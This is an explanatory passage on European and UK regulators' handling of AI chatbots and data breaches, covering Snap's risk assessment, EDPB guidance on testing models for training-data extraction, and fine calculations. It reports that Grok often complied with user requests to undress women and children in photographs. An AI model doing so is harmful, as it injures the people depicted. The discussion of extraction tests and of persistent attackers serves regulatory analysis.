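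The Garante's action against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 is much less informative about safeguards, because the two companies behind the service refused to explain theirs and so gave the authority little reason to discuss whether they were good enough. The Garante asked what data the companies collected, why, on what legal basis and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this answer wholly insufficient and restricted the processing of Italian users' data within days.

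### Why Snap's fifth risk assessment passed

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in February 2023, using OpenAI's technology. In the chatbot's first weeks, more than a third of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a company to assess the impact on people before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put them at high risk. Snap wrote four versions of its assessment between February and May. In October the ICO provisionally concluded that all four were inadequate and proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate one.

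Snap submitted a fifth version in November, and the ICO closed the case without a penalty. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) is one of the few published documents in which an authority explains why it accepted a company's work.

| What the assessment must contain | The ICO's criticism of earlier versions | What the fifth version added |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the processing | Gaps on sensitive data and on how long Snap kept data | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft did with messages, and storage periods for each type of data |
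| Necessity and proportionality | No analysis of how a chatbot differs from a search box | A discussion of whether people would confide more in a chatbot |
| Risks to people | Single-word ratings without reasons | Seven risks, with reasons for the likelihood and severity of each |
| Measures against the risks | No additional measures for teenagers in the first two versions, and vague claims about data policies | Measures specific to teenagers, the expected effect of each safeguard, and reasons for rejecting alternatives |

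For example, Snap considered it probable that teenagers would not understand how My AI used their data, and rated the possible harm significant and the overall risk high. It then explained which information it would give them and why this reduced the remaining risk to low. For sensitive data, such as messages about health or sexuality, Snap rated the risk medium both before and after its safeguards. An assessment can therefore pass even if it records a remaining risk.

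The ICO judged the quality of Snap's analysis, not whether its conclusions were right. It relied on an English High Court ruling that a company must exercise reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry, and fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. For instance, the ICO made no finding on whether it was reasonable for Snap to conclude that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. In the Temu case, by contrast, the European Commission compared the company's assessment with test purchases.

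Snap also checked the chatbot's output against a list of terms, scanned images, and answered some sensitive queries with vetted information. The ICO described these measures but did not rule on how well they worked, and it redacted some details. Other developers can use the decision as a guide to writing an assessment, but it sets no limit on how many harmful answers a filter may let through.

The outcome was lenient. Snap's My AI had run for almost nine months before the company produced an assessment that the ICO accepted, whereas the Garante fined OpenAI partly because OpenAI did its paperwork after the launch. The ICO could reply that it aimed to protect users and that Snap had now done the analysis. But a competitor might conclude that it can launch first and write a serious assessment only if the regulator asks for one.

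### European guidance on models

The Italian restriction led the EDPB to set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023. In preliminary views published in May 2024, the taskforce wrote that companies cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR's requirements. It recognised that a model which generates probable text is not necessarily meant to provide facts, but that users are likely to believe what it produces. A warning about unreliable answers helps with transparency but does not satisfy the separate principle that personal data must be accurate. OpenAI had told the Garante that no language model can be 100% accurate, but the taskforce did not say how accurate a model must be.

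In August 2024 Ireland's DPC went to court to stop X from training xAI's chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop using posts collected that summer. The DPC then asked the EDPB for more detailed guidance, and the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

One question was whether a model trained on personal data can itself be anonymous, in which case the GDPR would not apply to it. The EDPB requires that the likelihood of extracting training data about people from the model, or of obtaining them through queries, even by accident, be insignificant. An authority must consider all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. Several kinds of measure count towards this:

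- choosing sources carefully and removing or masking personal data before training;
- training methods that make a model less likely to memorise individual records, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise;
- filters and other measures that stop the model from revealing personal data;
- tests against known attacks, including attempts to make the model repeat its training data or to find out whether a particular person's data were in it.

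The EDPB warned that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covers. Even for those attacks, passing does not rule out leaks. If a developer tries 10,000 typical extraction prompts and none reveals personal data, the true leak rate could still, statistically, be as high as about 0.03%. If users sent 10 million such prompts a day, the model could leak personal data up to about 3,000 times a day.

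The EDPB also listed the documents an authority may ask to see. They include the impact assessment or the reasons for not making one, the advice of the developer's data protection officer, the threat models behind the safeguards, the information given to companies that use the model about remaining risks, and test reports that show who tested the model, when and how. If the authority cannot confirm from these documents that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. This gives developers a strong reason to keep records of failed tests as well as successful ones.

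Mitigation also matters when a developer relies on legitimate interests. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's interests do not override it. Measures that reduce the impact on people can change the outcome of that last test, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Publishing a compulsory privacy notice therefore does not count. Measures that might count include an unconditional right to opt out before training starts, a delay between collecting data and using them, and the exclusion of websites that object to automated copying. The EDPB did not give any of these measures a fixed weight.

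If a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities can impose a fine, restrict its use or order the developer to delete data, retrain the model or erase it. The opinion does not cover data protection by design or impact assessments, the duties at issue in the OpenAI and Snap cases.

### Grok's manipulated images

At the turn of 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. The resulting investigations bear more directly on misuse than the earlier cases, because the harm came from users' deliberate requests.

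The ICO opened investigations into X and xAI in February 2026, partly to determine whether the companies built appropriate safeguards into Grok's design and deployment to prevent harmful manipulated images. The same month, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had complied with the GDPR, including its rules on data protection by design and impact assessments. The DPC was already investigating the use of public posts to train Grok. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, had begun investigating X in January.

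On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a DSA case concerning X as a very large platform. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X sent it an assessment before launching them. The Commission can ask for that assessment without first deciding how many harmful images a good filter should have blocked.

X restricted the editing of real people's images after the scandal. As with British Airways' later login controls, this proves only that restrictions were feasible. The evidence that the misuse was foreseeable is that apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and that the Garante had restricted one of them, Clothoff, in October 2025. X could argue that no filter catches every disguised request. That would be a good defence if only a few images got through and they required elaborate tricks, but a poor one if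 a plain request was enough.

Italy's Garante (2026) also tried to influence users, issuing a formal warning to people who use platforms such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to generate content from other people's voices or images. The warning may deter some of them, but it does not settle what the companies should have done.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

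The service has four months from notification to meet the additional obligations, which gives it until January 2027 according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). The same obligations already apply to Temu and AliExpress, and they also include giving approved researchers access to data and having an independent compliance function.

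The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. A chatbot fits that definition well when it looks something up online and summarises it, but less well when it writes a poem or discusses a user's depression without searching. OpenAI could argue that its duties cover only search. The Commission could answer that users see one service and that the risks of search are hard to separate from those of its other uses.

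The Commission will probably ask the same questions it asked Temu and AliExpress, starting with whether the assessment contains evidence about the company's own service. It can test a chatbot even more easily than a marketplace, by typing in questions. But the same question can produce different answers, and a new model may behave differently from the old one, so the Commission would need to repeat each question many times and record which version it tested. Outsiders also cannot see private conversations, unlike public posts. OpenAI can study its own logs, but the GDPR limits how it may do so.

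### What the cases mean for misuse

The authorities asked about legal bases, notices, age checks, false statements, leaked data and sexual images. They did not examine in any of the decisions whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The GDPR covers only personal data, which instructions for making a toxin may not contain. The DSA's list of risks includes public security and public health, so the Commission could ask OpenAI about such instructions, but it has not yet published a decision that does so. The Commission can also request information about dangerous capabilities under the AI Act.

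Some of the Garante's reasoning carries over easily to frontier AI. OpenAI had a rule about parental permission but no means of enforcing it, and a developer that bans weapons research in its terms but does nothing to detect it is in the same position. The Garante's answer on age checks would also apply to a developer that installs no safeguard against misuse because experts disagree about the best one. The annulment weakens this reasoning as legal authority, but the argument is sound.

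The EDPB's opinion is the most useful on evidence, because testing whether personal data can be extracted from a model is much like testing whether dangerous instructions can be. In both cases an authority would want to know who the testers were, how much time they had, which attacks they tried and what failed. However, the EDPB's threshold of "insignificant" likelihood determines whether the GDPR applies to a model, not how strong a safeguard must be, so it would be a mistake to apply it to misuse under the AI Act.

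Age checks are also an easier problem in one respect. A child who gets past a check usually gains access to one account, and a company can estimate its error rate by testing volunteers of known ages. With requests for dangerous instructions, one success by the wrong person may matter more than thousands of blocked requests, and that person will keep trying different wordings. A low average failure rate could therefore be a poor guide to how well the safeguards resist a determined attacker. The Grok investigations may produce the first decision on safeguards that users tried to defeat, but a photograph altered to undress someone is easy to recognise on a public platform, while a dangerous answer in a private conversation may leave no public trace until somebody uses it.

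## Calculating the fine

An authority that finds an organisation's safeguards inadequate can order improvements, impose a fine or both. Each of the four laws sets a maximum fine but no minimum, and lists factors to weigh. Fines should be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, where "dissuasive" means large enough to discourage both the offender and others.

### The legal maximum

| Law | Breach | Maximum fine | Penalty for each day of delay |
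|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 83(4) | Duties on security (Article 32), data protection by design (Article 25) and breach notification (Article 33), among others | €10 million or 2% of turnover | None in the GDPR, but national law may add one |
| GDPR, Article 83(5) | Basic principles, including Article 5(1)(f) on security; people's rights; transfers of data outside the EU | €20 million or 4% of turnover | None in the GDPR, but national law may add one |
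| NIS2, Article 34, essential entities | Security measures and incident reporting | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover | National law may add one |
| NIS2, Article 34, important entities | Security measures and incident reporting | At least €7 million or 1.4% of turnover | National law may add one |
| DSA, Article 74 | Any DSA duty of a very large platform or search engine | 6% of turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
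| AI Act, Article 101 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; refusing information or access to the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Mentioned, but without a ceiling |

Turnover means worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Where the table gives both a fixed sum and a percentage, the higher applies. In every such row, the percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. The NIS2 figures are the lowest maximum that a country may set, so national law can allow larger fines.

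Daily penalties push a company to end a breach or obey an order. Under Article 76 of the DSA, a platform with a yearly turnover of €50 billion could owe up to about €6.8 million a day. NIS2 lets each country decide whether its authorities may impose such penalties. National law can also allow them in GDPR cases, as in the CNIL's order to the Loire hospital.

Article 101 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, refers to a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors that determine the amount, but it does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose one. An ordinary fine would have a clearer legal basis, and the Commission can also impose one on a provider that ignores its measures.

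### How one extra charge doubles the maximum

Poor security can breach both Article 32 of the GDPR, which carries the lower maximum fine, and Article 5(1)(f), which requires almost the same thing but carries the higher one. An authority that relies on both articles, rather than on Article 32 alone, therefore doubles the maximum fine, usually without needing more evidence. It cannot add the two maximums together, because Article 83(3) caps the total for linked breaches at the maximum for the most serious one.

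A company could object that this makes the lower maximum meaningless for security failures, since almost any breach of Article 32 will also breach Article 5(1)(f), and that the specific article should displace the general one. The objection has some force, but the legislature included security among the basic principles and set the higher maximum for all of them. The lower maximum also still matters for processors, the companies that handle data for others, because Article 32 binds them directly while Article 5 makes the controller responsible.

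### The EDPB's five steps

National authorities long disagreed about how large GDPR fines should be. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, most of the disputes these authorities took to the EDPB concerned the amount, including those over Meta and the hotel group Accor. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) gave them a common five-step method.

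The authority first identifies the conduct it is punishing. If the pharmacy's weak login protection breaches two articles, that is one piece of conduct, so the limit for linked breaches applies. If the pharmacy also secretly sells customers' addresses to advertisers, the sale is separate conduct with its own maximum. The total fine can then exceed the maximum for the gravest breach, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

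In the second step the authority sets a starting amount. It considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the kinds of data affected. It then puts the breach into one of three bands.

| Seriousness | Starting amount as a share of the legal maximum |
|---|---|
| Low | 0% to 10% |
| Medium | 10% to 20% |
| High | 20% to 100% |

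For a smaller company, the authority may base the rest of the calculation on only a fraction of that amount. The EDPB changed these fractions after a public consultation, so articles about the 2022 draft give different figures.

| Yearly turnover | Share of the starting amount that the authority may use |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3% to 2% |
| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5% to 10% |
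| €50 million to €100 million | 8% to 20% |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15% to 50% |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40% to 100% |
| Over €500 million | No reduction, because the maximum already rises with turnover |

The third step covers the company's behaviour before and after the breach. Earlier breaches, profits from the breach and disregard of previous orders can raise the fine, while helping the people affected can lower it. The authority should count each factor only once, so sensitive data that already raised the starting amount should not raise the fine again. The EDPB also treats notification of a data breach as neutral, because the GDPR requires it anyway. Authorities do not always follow this strictly. For example, the Italian authority gave Wind Tre credit for prompt notification.

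Fourth, the authority checks that the fine does not exceed the legal maximum. Finally, it considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can raise or lower it again. A company that cannot pay may ask for a reduction at this point, but needs objective evidence that the fine would threaten its survival.

The EDPB describes the calculation as "no mere mathematical exercise". An authority does not have to state the exact starting amount or the effect of each factor, but it must at least explain how serious it considered the breach, which turnover it used, and which aggravating and mitigating factors it applied.

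### A worked example

Suppose the online pharmacy has a yearly turnover of €80 million and is not part of a larger group. Criminals used stolen passwords to open 10,000 of its 200,000 accounts, and the pharmacy had no leaked-password check or second login step. The authority finds that the pharmacy breached Articles 5(1)(f) and 32. The percentages below are invented but fall within the EDPB's bands.

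| Step | Reasoning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conduct | One failure, so the limit for linked breaches applies | – |
| 2. Legal maximum | 4% of turnover is only €3.2 million, so the fixed sum applies | €20,000,000 |
| 2. Seriousness | 20%, the top of the medium band: the data reveal illnesses, but the attack was short and reached 5% of the accounts | €4,000,000 |
| 2. Turnover | 15% of that amount, from the band for €50 million to €100 million | €600,000 |
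| 3. Behaviour | 20% more for an earlier, similar breach; 10% less because the pharmacy paid for identity monitoring for its customers | €660,000 |
| 4. Maximum | Far below €20 million | €660,000 |
| 5. Proportionality | No change | €660,000 |

In the last step, the authority could compare the fine with what the pharmacy saved. The second login step would have cost €100,000 a year. If the pharmacy had put it off for four years, it would have saved €400,000, and a fine of €660,000 would leave it worse off. After eight years it would have saved €800,000, which would give the authority a good reason to raise the fine.

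With the same percentages, a case based on Article 32 alone would have ended at €330,000. The choice of percentages affects the result even more. Two authorities that both consider the breach of medium seriousness could arrive at amounts between €160,000 and €800,000 after the second step. If one of them considers it highly serious, which is plausible for records of people's medicines, the upper end rises to €4 million.

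The next table compares the pharmacy's maximum fines with those of a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The pharmacy is too small for the DSA's systemic-risk duties and does not develop AI models, so its last two figures are only for comparison. It could fall under NIS2, depending on national law and its exact activities.

| Law | Pharmacy, €80 million | Large company, €50 billion |
|---|---|---|
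| GDPR, Article 32 alone | €10 million | €1 billion |
| GDPR, with Article 5(1)(f) | €20 million | €2 billion |
| NIS2, important entity | €7 million | €700 million |
| NIS2, essential entity | €10 million | €1 billion |
| DSA | €4.8 million | €3 billion |
| AI Act | €15 million | €1.5 billion |

The DSA caps fines only as a percentage of turnover, so its maximum is the lowest of the three for the pharmacy and the highest for the large company. Under the GDPR, the pharmacy's maximum equals 25% of its yearly turnover, compared with 4% for the large company. The EDPB's reductions for small companies correct most of this imbalance.

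### South Staffordshire: from £17.5 million to £963,900

The ICO is no longer bound by EDPB guidelines but follows a similar method of its own. It published an unusually complete calculation when it fined a British water company in May 2026. Its *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) describes how an attacker got in through a phishing email in September 2020, stayed dormant until May 2022 and then moved through the network. The company noticed in July 2022, when its systems slowed down. The attacker published the data of about 633,887 people on the dark web.

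The ICO based the breaches of Article 5(1)(f) and Article 32 on the same four basic failings. Administrator accounts had too much access, so the attacker met little resistance. In December 2021 the company's outside security team was monitoring only 5% of its IT environment. Some devices still ran Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2015. The company did no vulnerability scans between September 2020 and May 2022, and the attacker exploited a flaw that had been public since August 2020.

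| Stage | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | 4% of the group's £385 million turnover is £15.4 million, so the UK's fixed sum applies | £17,500,000 |
| Seriousness | 15%, in the medium band | £2,625,000 |
| Turnover | 85% of that amount | £2,231,250 |
| Mitigating factors | 20% less | £1,785,000 |
| Proportionality | 10% less | £1,606,500 |
| Settlement | 40% less | £963,900 |

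The fine came to about 0.25% of turnover, or £1.52 for each person whose data the attacker published. If the ICO had relied only on Article 32 and kept the same percentages, the maximum would have been £8.7 million and the fine about £479,000.

The notice is useful guidance for companies that want to estimate their exposure, as a law firm commentary on Mondaq says, because anyone can repeat the multiplication. But the result depends mostly on the 15% figure, and the ICO did not explain why it chose 15% over 11% or 19%. It cited the number of people affected, the bank details among the data, the negligence and the length of the breach. On the other hand, very little of the data belonged to the GDPR's most sensitive categories. An authority that gave more weight to the twenty months in which nobody noticed the intruder could have chosen the high band. At 25%, the same reductions would have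 led to a fine of about £1.6 million.

The reductions are also open to criticism. In the published notice, the ICO withheld its reasons for the 10% cut. It counted the company's early admission as a mitigating factor, then gave a much larger discount for a settlement in which the company admitted everything. The settlement discount has a different purpose, mainly to reflect the resources the ICO saved, but both reductions reward some of the same behaviour.

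Capita, an outsourcing company that suffered a breach in 2023, obtained a larger reduction. The ICO had proposed a fine of £45 million and settled for £14 million in October 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Both cases suggest that a company can save more through its conduct in the investigation than by disputing one of the smaller percentages.

### Intent or negligence

The CJEU held in two judgments on 5 December 2023 that authorities can impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. In one of them, *Deutsche Wohnen*, Case C-807/21, the Berlin data protection authority had fined a housing company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. A German court stopped the case because the authority had not traced the breach to a particular person in the company. The CJEU held that an authority can fine a company directly, without identifying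 such a person.

In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (NVSC), Case C-683/21, Lithuania's public health centre had commissioned a Covid-19 app but never completed the purchase. The CJEU applied the same requirement of fault. It added that a controller can be fined for what a contractor does with data on its behalf, unless the contractor acts for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to.

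Negligence is fairly easy to establish. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised it was breaking the GDPR. Its directors need not have known about the conduct. In the South Staffordshire notice, the ICO dealt with negligence in a single sentence, which is understandable because the company was running an operating system seven years after its support ended.

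The requirement matters more in borderline cases. Suppose the pharmacy had chosen the leaked-password check after a careful, documented assessment, and the authority later decided the risk called for a second login step. The pharmacy could argue that it was not negligent because a careful company might have reached the same conclusion. Its written reasons would be its best evidence. The authority could still order it to add the second login step, because the two judgments concern fines, not corrective orders.

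Like the AI Act, the DSA expressly lets the Commission fine only intentional or negligent breaches. NIS2, much like the GDPR, lists intent and negligence among the factors an authority must consider. A company could therefore argue that the CJEU's reasoning also applies to NIS2 fines, though the two judgments do not decide this.

### Whose turnover counts

The percentage maximums are based on the turnover of an "undertaking", a term from competition law for an economic unit that may include many companies. In *ILVA* (2025), Case C-383/23, Danish prosecutors accused a furniture chain of keeping the data of about 350,000 former customers too long. They asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, based partly on the turnover of the group that owned the chain. The first court imposed 100,000 kroner because it considered only the chain's turnover. The CJEU held that the group's turnover determines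 the maximum fine under the GDPR. It also held that an authority or court must consider the undertaking when assessing how much the offender can actually pay.

The pharmacy's fine could be much higher under a new owner. If a group with a turnover of €2 billion bought it, the maximum would rise from €20 million to €80 million, and the reduction for small companies would no longer apply. A starting amount of 20% would then be €16 million instead of €600,000, even though the pharmacy, its customers and the breach were the same. The GDPR uses the group's turnover because a fine of €600,000 would hardly affect the owner, who decides on the security budget. The obvious objection is that this punishes a local failure according to sales in unrelated businesses. The *ILVA* judgment does not require a fine in proportion to the group's size, so an authority can still lower the result in the final step.

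It is less certain that fines under the AI Act can be based on group turnover. Article 101 refers to the provider's own worldwide turnover, and the Act, unlike the DSA, does not define turnover by reference to competition law. The Commission could still argue that group turnover counts, but a provider owned by a much larger company would have a reasonable case against this.

### How the Commission reached €120 million for X

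The Commission's first DSA fining decision, issued against X in December 2025, contains far less arithmetic. The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it the following month, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). The Commission fined X for selling "verified" badges without reliably checking who was behind an account, running a database of advertisements that was hard to search, and keeping researchers from public data, not for breaches concerning systemic risk.

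The fines chapter of the European Commission's decision on X (2025) goes through the DSA's factors in turn:

- **Nature:** The badges were a particularly serious breach because they directly harmed users. The other two breaches were serious because they obstructed research and supervision.
- **Gravity:** All three breaches were serious. X had more than 94 million monthly users in the EU, over twice the threshold for a very large platform.
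- **Duration:** At least 27 months, which the Commission called medium.
- **Recurrence and aggravating circumstances:** None.
- **Mitigating circumstances:** The DSA was new and this was the first decision under it.

The Commission then set the fines at €45 million for the badges, €35 million for the advertising database and €40 million for the restrictions on researchers. It gave no starting amount, no percentage for seriousness and no value for the mitigating factor. It also wrote that it had to consider what X gained from the breaches, such as income from badge subscriptions, but did not estimate those gains.

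X complained that the assessment lacked "context and quantification". The Commission replied that seriousness is a qualitative judgement. It relied on EU competition cases in which the courts held that, where no guidelines exist, the Commission need only state clearly which factors it took into account. That may be enough in law, but a reader who learns why the fine for the badges was higher than the fine for the database still can't find out why the difference was €10 million.

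X also argued that it could not have been negligent, because the obligations were new and vague and the Commission had given no guidance. The Commission answered that companies must work out their duties from the day a law applies, and that X could not have been unaware of its breaches. X's argument was weak because the DSA expressly requires a searchable advertising database. It would be stronger against a fine under Article 35, where a platform must judge which measures are reasonable.

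The dispute about turnover resembled the one in *ILVA*. X wanted the Commission to consider only its Irish subsidiary. The Commission treated all the businesses that Elon Musk ultimately controls as one economic unit, and made Musk and three companies jointly liable for the fines. X did not provide the turnover of the whole unit, but this made no difference because each fine was below 6% of the turnover of X Holdings, the only company that had supplied figures.

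The Commission applied the 6% limit to each breach separately, so three breaches could in theory cost a platform up to 18% of its yearly turnover. The GDPR rules this out for linked processing operations. In practice the fines were far smaller, and Fabbri thinks large platforms probably worry more about revealing how their systems work than about paying fines.

### Predictability against deterrence

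DIGITALEUROPE (2022), an industry association, asked the EDPB for a clearer starting point and warned that authorities would otherwise reach different results. The EDPB aimed for common starting points but accepted that outcomes would vary. It cited settled case law that guidance need not let a company calculate its fine exactly. This is sensible because a company that knows its fine in advance can treat it as a business expense and compare it with the cost of compliance.

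Judging by the pharmacy's figures, this worry seems overstated, because the chance of a fine matters more than its exact size. The pharmacy faced a 20% chance of a successful attack each year. If one notified breach in 75 led to a fine, which is roughly the rate implied by the European totals for 2025, the expected cost of a €660,000 fine would be only €1,760 a year, compared with €100,000 for the second login step. Even for the maximum fine of €20 million, the expected cost would be about €53,000 a year. A serious theft of health data is much more likely to lead to a fine than an average notified breach, but even if one such theft in five did so, the expected cost of the €660,000 fine would be only €26,400 a year.

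A company that considered only fines would thus skip the second login step whether or not it could predict the amount. Larger fines would help somewhat, but authorities could achieve more by investigating more breaches and by inspecting companies before breaches happen. Compensation claims and lost customers add to the cost of a breach, although no authority controls them.

If an authority publishes its percentages, a company can check whether it was treated like others, and a court can see which step went wrong. The ICO's notice allows both, even though no company could have predicted the 15%. The Commission could do the same under the DSA by publishing the percentage it assigns to seriousness and the value of each reduction. It would still be free to choose a higher percentage in the next case.

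The EDPB lets authorities set a fixed fine for certain infringements and recommends that they announce the amount beforehand. Fixed fines can suit simple infringements such as a missed deadline, which look much the same in every company. Inadequate security varies too much for a fixed fine, since the same missing login step could expose a furniture shop's delivery dates or a clinic's psychiatric notes.

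## How long cases take and what happens on appeal

Fines like those against X and British Airways usually come about two years after the authority takes up the case, and an appeal can add several more years. Until the appeals are over, other companies cannot be sure that the authority's view of the law will stand.

### From the first report to the decision

The table covers six cases from earlier sections. Time runs from the day the company notified the authority of the breach in the three GDPR cases, and from the day the Commission opened formal proceedings in the three DSA cases. For X, that was in December 2023, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). "Provisional findings" means the ICO's notice of intent to fine or the Commission's preliminary findings.

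| Case | Start | Decision | Months to provisional findings | Months from then to decision | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | September 2018 | October 2020 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Marriott | November 2018 | October 2020 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Facebook's 2018 breach | September 2018 | December 2024 | – | – | 75 |
| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
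| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | 15 | 13 | 28 |

The median for the six cases is about 24.5 months, and the long Facebook case raises the average to 32. That is too few cases for a forecast, and all of them involve large international companies. National cases vary more. The French authority fined the Loire hospital, and the Swedish authority fined Miljödata, about 13 months after the attacks, while the ICO fined South Staffordshire almost four years after the company noticed its intruder.

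The measured length of a case also depends on the starting date. Temu's case lasted 23 months counted from the Commission's first request for information, and Marriott's lasted about six years counted from the break-in. The table also leaves out unfinished proceedings. On 17 November 2026, more than two years after opening the Temu case, the Commission issued new preliminary findings that the marketplace's measures against illegal products were inadequate (Hancock, *EU verwarnt Temu erneut wegen des Vertriebs illegaler Produkte*).

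### Why cases take so long

In four of the five cases with provisional findings, the authority took longer after those findings than before them. Much of that time is spent while the company exercises its right to examine the file and reply in writing, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* describes for AliExpress. The Commission has to protect other companies' business secrets in the file, then read the reply and check any new evidence.

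Cutting this stage short would be risky. X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission fined over X, claims in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and denied the company full access to the file. If the court agrees, it could annul the decision without considering whether X's badges deceived anyone.

A company may also benefit when a case takes longer. UK law gave the ICO six months to turn its notices to British Airways and Marriott into fines, but allowed an extension if the companies agreed, and both did. During the extension, the ICO abandoned the internal procedure it had used to set its original, much higher figures.

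Cooperation between countries is another common explanation for delay. Under the GDPR, the lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object, and the EDPB settles disputes they cannot resolve. Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* notes criticism of this system for delays and inconsistent national procedures. But cooperation does not explain most of the delay in the Facebook case, because Ireland's DPC sent out its draft in September 2024, six years after the breach, and no authority objected. The DPC also took more than five years over Meta's plain-text passwords. A backlog in Dublin can delay cases that affect people throughout the EU.

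There is little published evidence that understaffing delayed any of these six cases, though it would be a natural reason for such a backlog.

Authorities can restrict a service much faster than they can punish a company. Italy's Garante restricted ChatGPT ten days after the bug that exposed users' conversations, but took more than a year and a half to decide on a fine. By then, Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority.

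### New deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 sets procedural rules only for GDPR cases that affect people in several countries. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*) but applies only from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, *Cross-Border Processing Complaints*, 2025). According to Matheson, it covers both complaints and authorities' own investigations that begin after that date.

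Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR Enforcement* describes a 15-month limit for complex cases, which can be extended once by up to 12 months, and a 12-month limit for a simplified procedure. These figures come from the political agreement of June 2025, so they need checking against the final text. The lead authority must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, which should bring out disagreements before it has spent years on an investigation. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* mentions an electronic file shared between the authorities, which should serve the same purpose.

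An authority would have 27 months with the full extension. The British Airways and Marriott cases would have met that limit but not the basic 15-month one. The Facebook case would have had to end around December 2020 instead of December 2024.

A deadline may also change what authorities investigate. An authority can establish in a few hours that a company notified a breach late, but might need a year to establish whether the company's monitoring matched the state of the art. If short of time, it could drop the monitoring charge and pursue only the late notification, and companies would then learn even less about what "appropriate" security means. The DSA sets no deadline for closing proceedings, so the Commission doesn't face this pressure.

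### How closely courts review a decision

A company has two months and ten days to challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court. It can then appeal to the CJEU, but only on points of law. Companies challenge GDPR and NIS2 decisions in national courts, which can ask the CJEU how to interpret EU law.

The General Court decides for itself what the law means. When it reviews complex technical or economic assessments, it checks whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it covers everything relevant, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusion, but it does not replace the Commission's assessment with its own. This review can still be close. In 2022 the General Court annulled most of the Commission's decision against the chipmaker Intel, including a €1.06 billion fine, largely because of errors in the economic analysis.

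Under the DSA, the court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, as it can under competition law and the AI Act, so a company that appeals runs a small risk of ending up with a higher one. In 2022, the court upheld most of a competition decision about Google's Android system but recalculated the fine, cutting it from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

The best example of restraint under the DSA concerns Stripchat, an adult website. Its owner, Technius, told the Commission that the site had about 31 million monthly users in the EU, well below the threshold of 45 million for very large platforms. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Technius had taken the number of visitors and removed 49% to exclude people who looked at one page and left. The Commission thought the visitor figure already excluded most of these people,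 so it used a figure of about 62 million and designated the site a very large platform in December 2023.

The General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026. No law prescribes a method for counting users, but the court held that the Commission could reject the company's method if it gave sufficient reasons, and did not have to work out a better percentage itself. Technius later lowered its estimate for the same period to about 37 million, but according to PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*, the court allowed the Commission to rely on the information available when it made the designation. When an authority examines their security after an attack, companies likewise ask not to be judged with hindsight.

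The judgment is only a partial guide to how the court would review a finding that safeguards were inadequate, because counting visitors is a narrower question than deciding whether a marketplace has enough moderators. The presumption of innocence also applies to a fine but not to a designation.

National courts may go further in GDPR cases. In *SCHUFA* (Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22), the CJEU held in December 2023 that an authority's binding decision on a complaint must be open to full judicial review, not just review of whether the authority handled the complaint properly. The Hesse savings bank case confirmed that the authority still has some discretion over whether to use a corrective power and which one to use.

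### Challenges under the Digital Services Act

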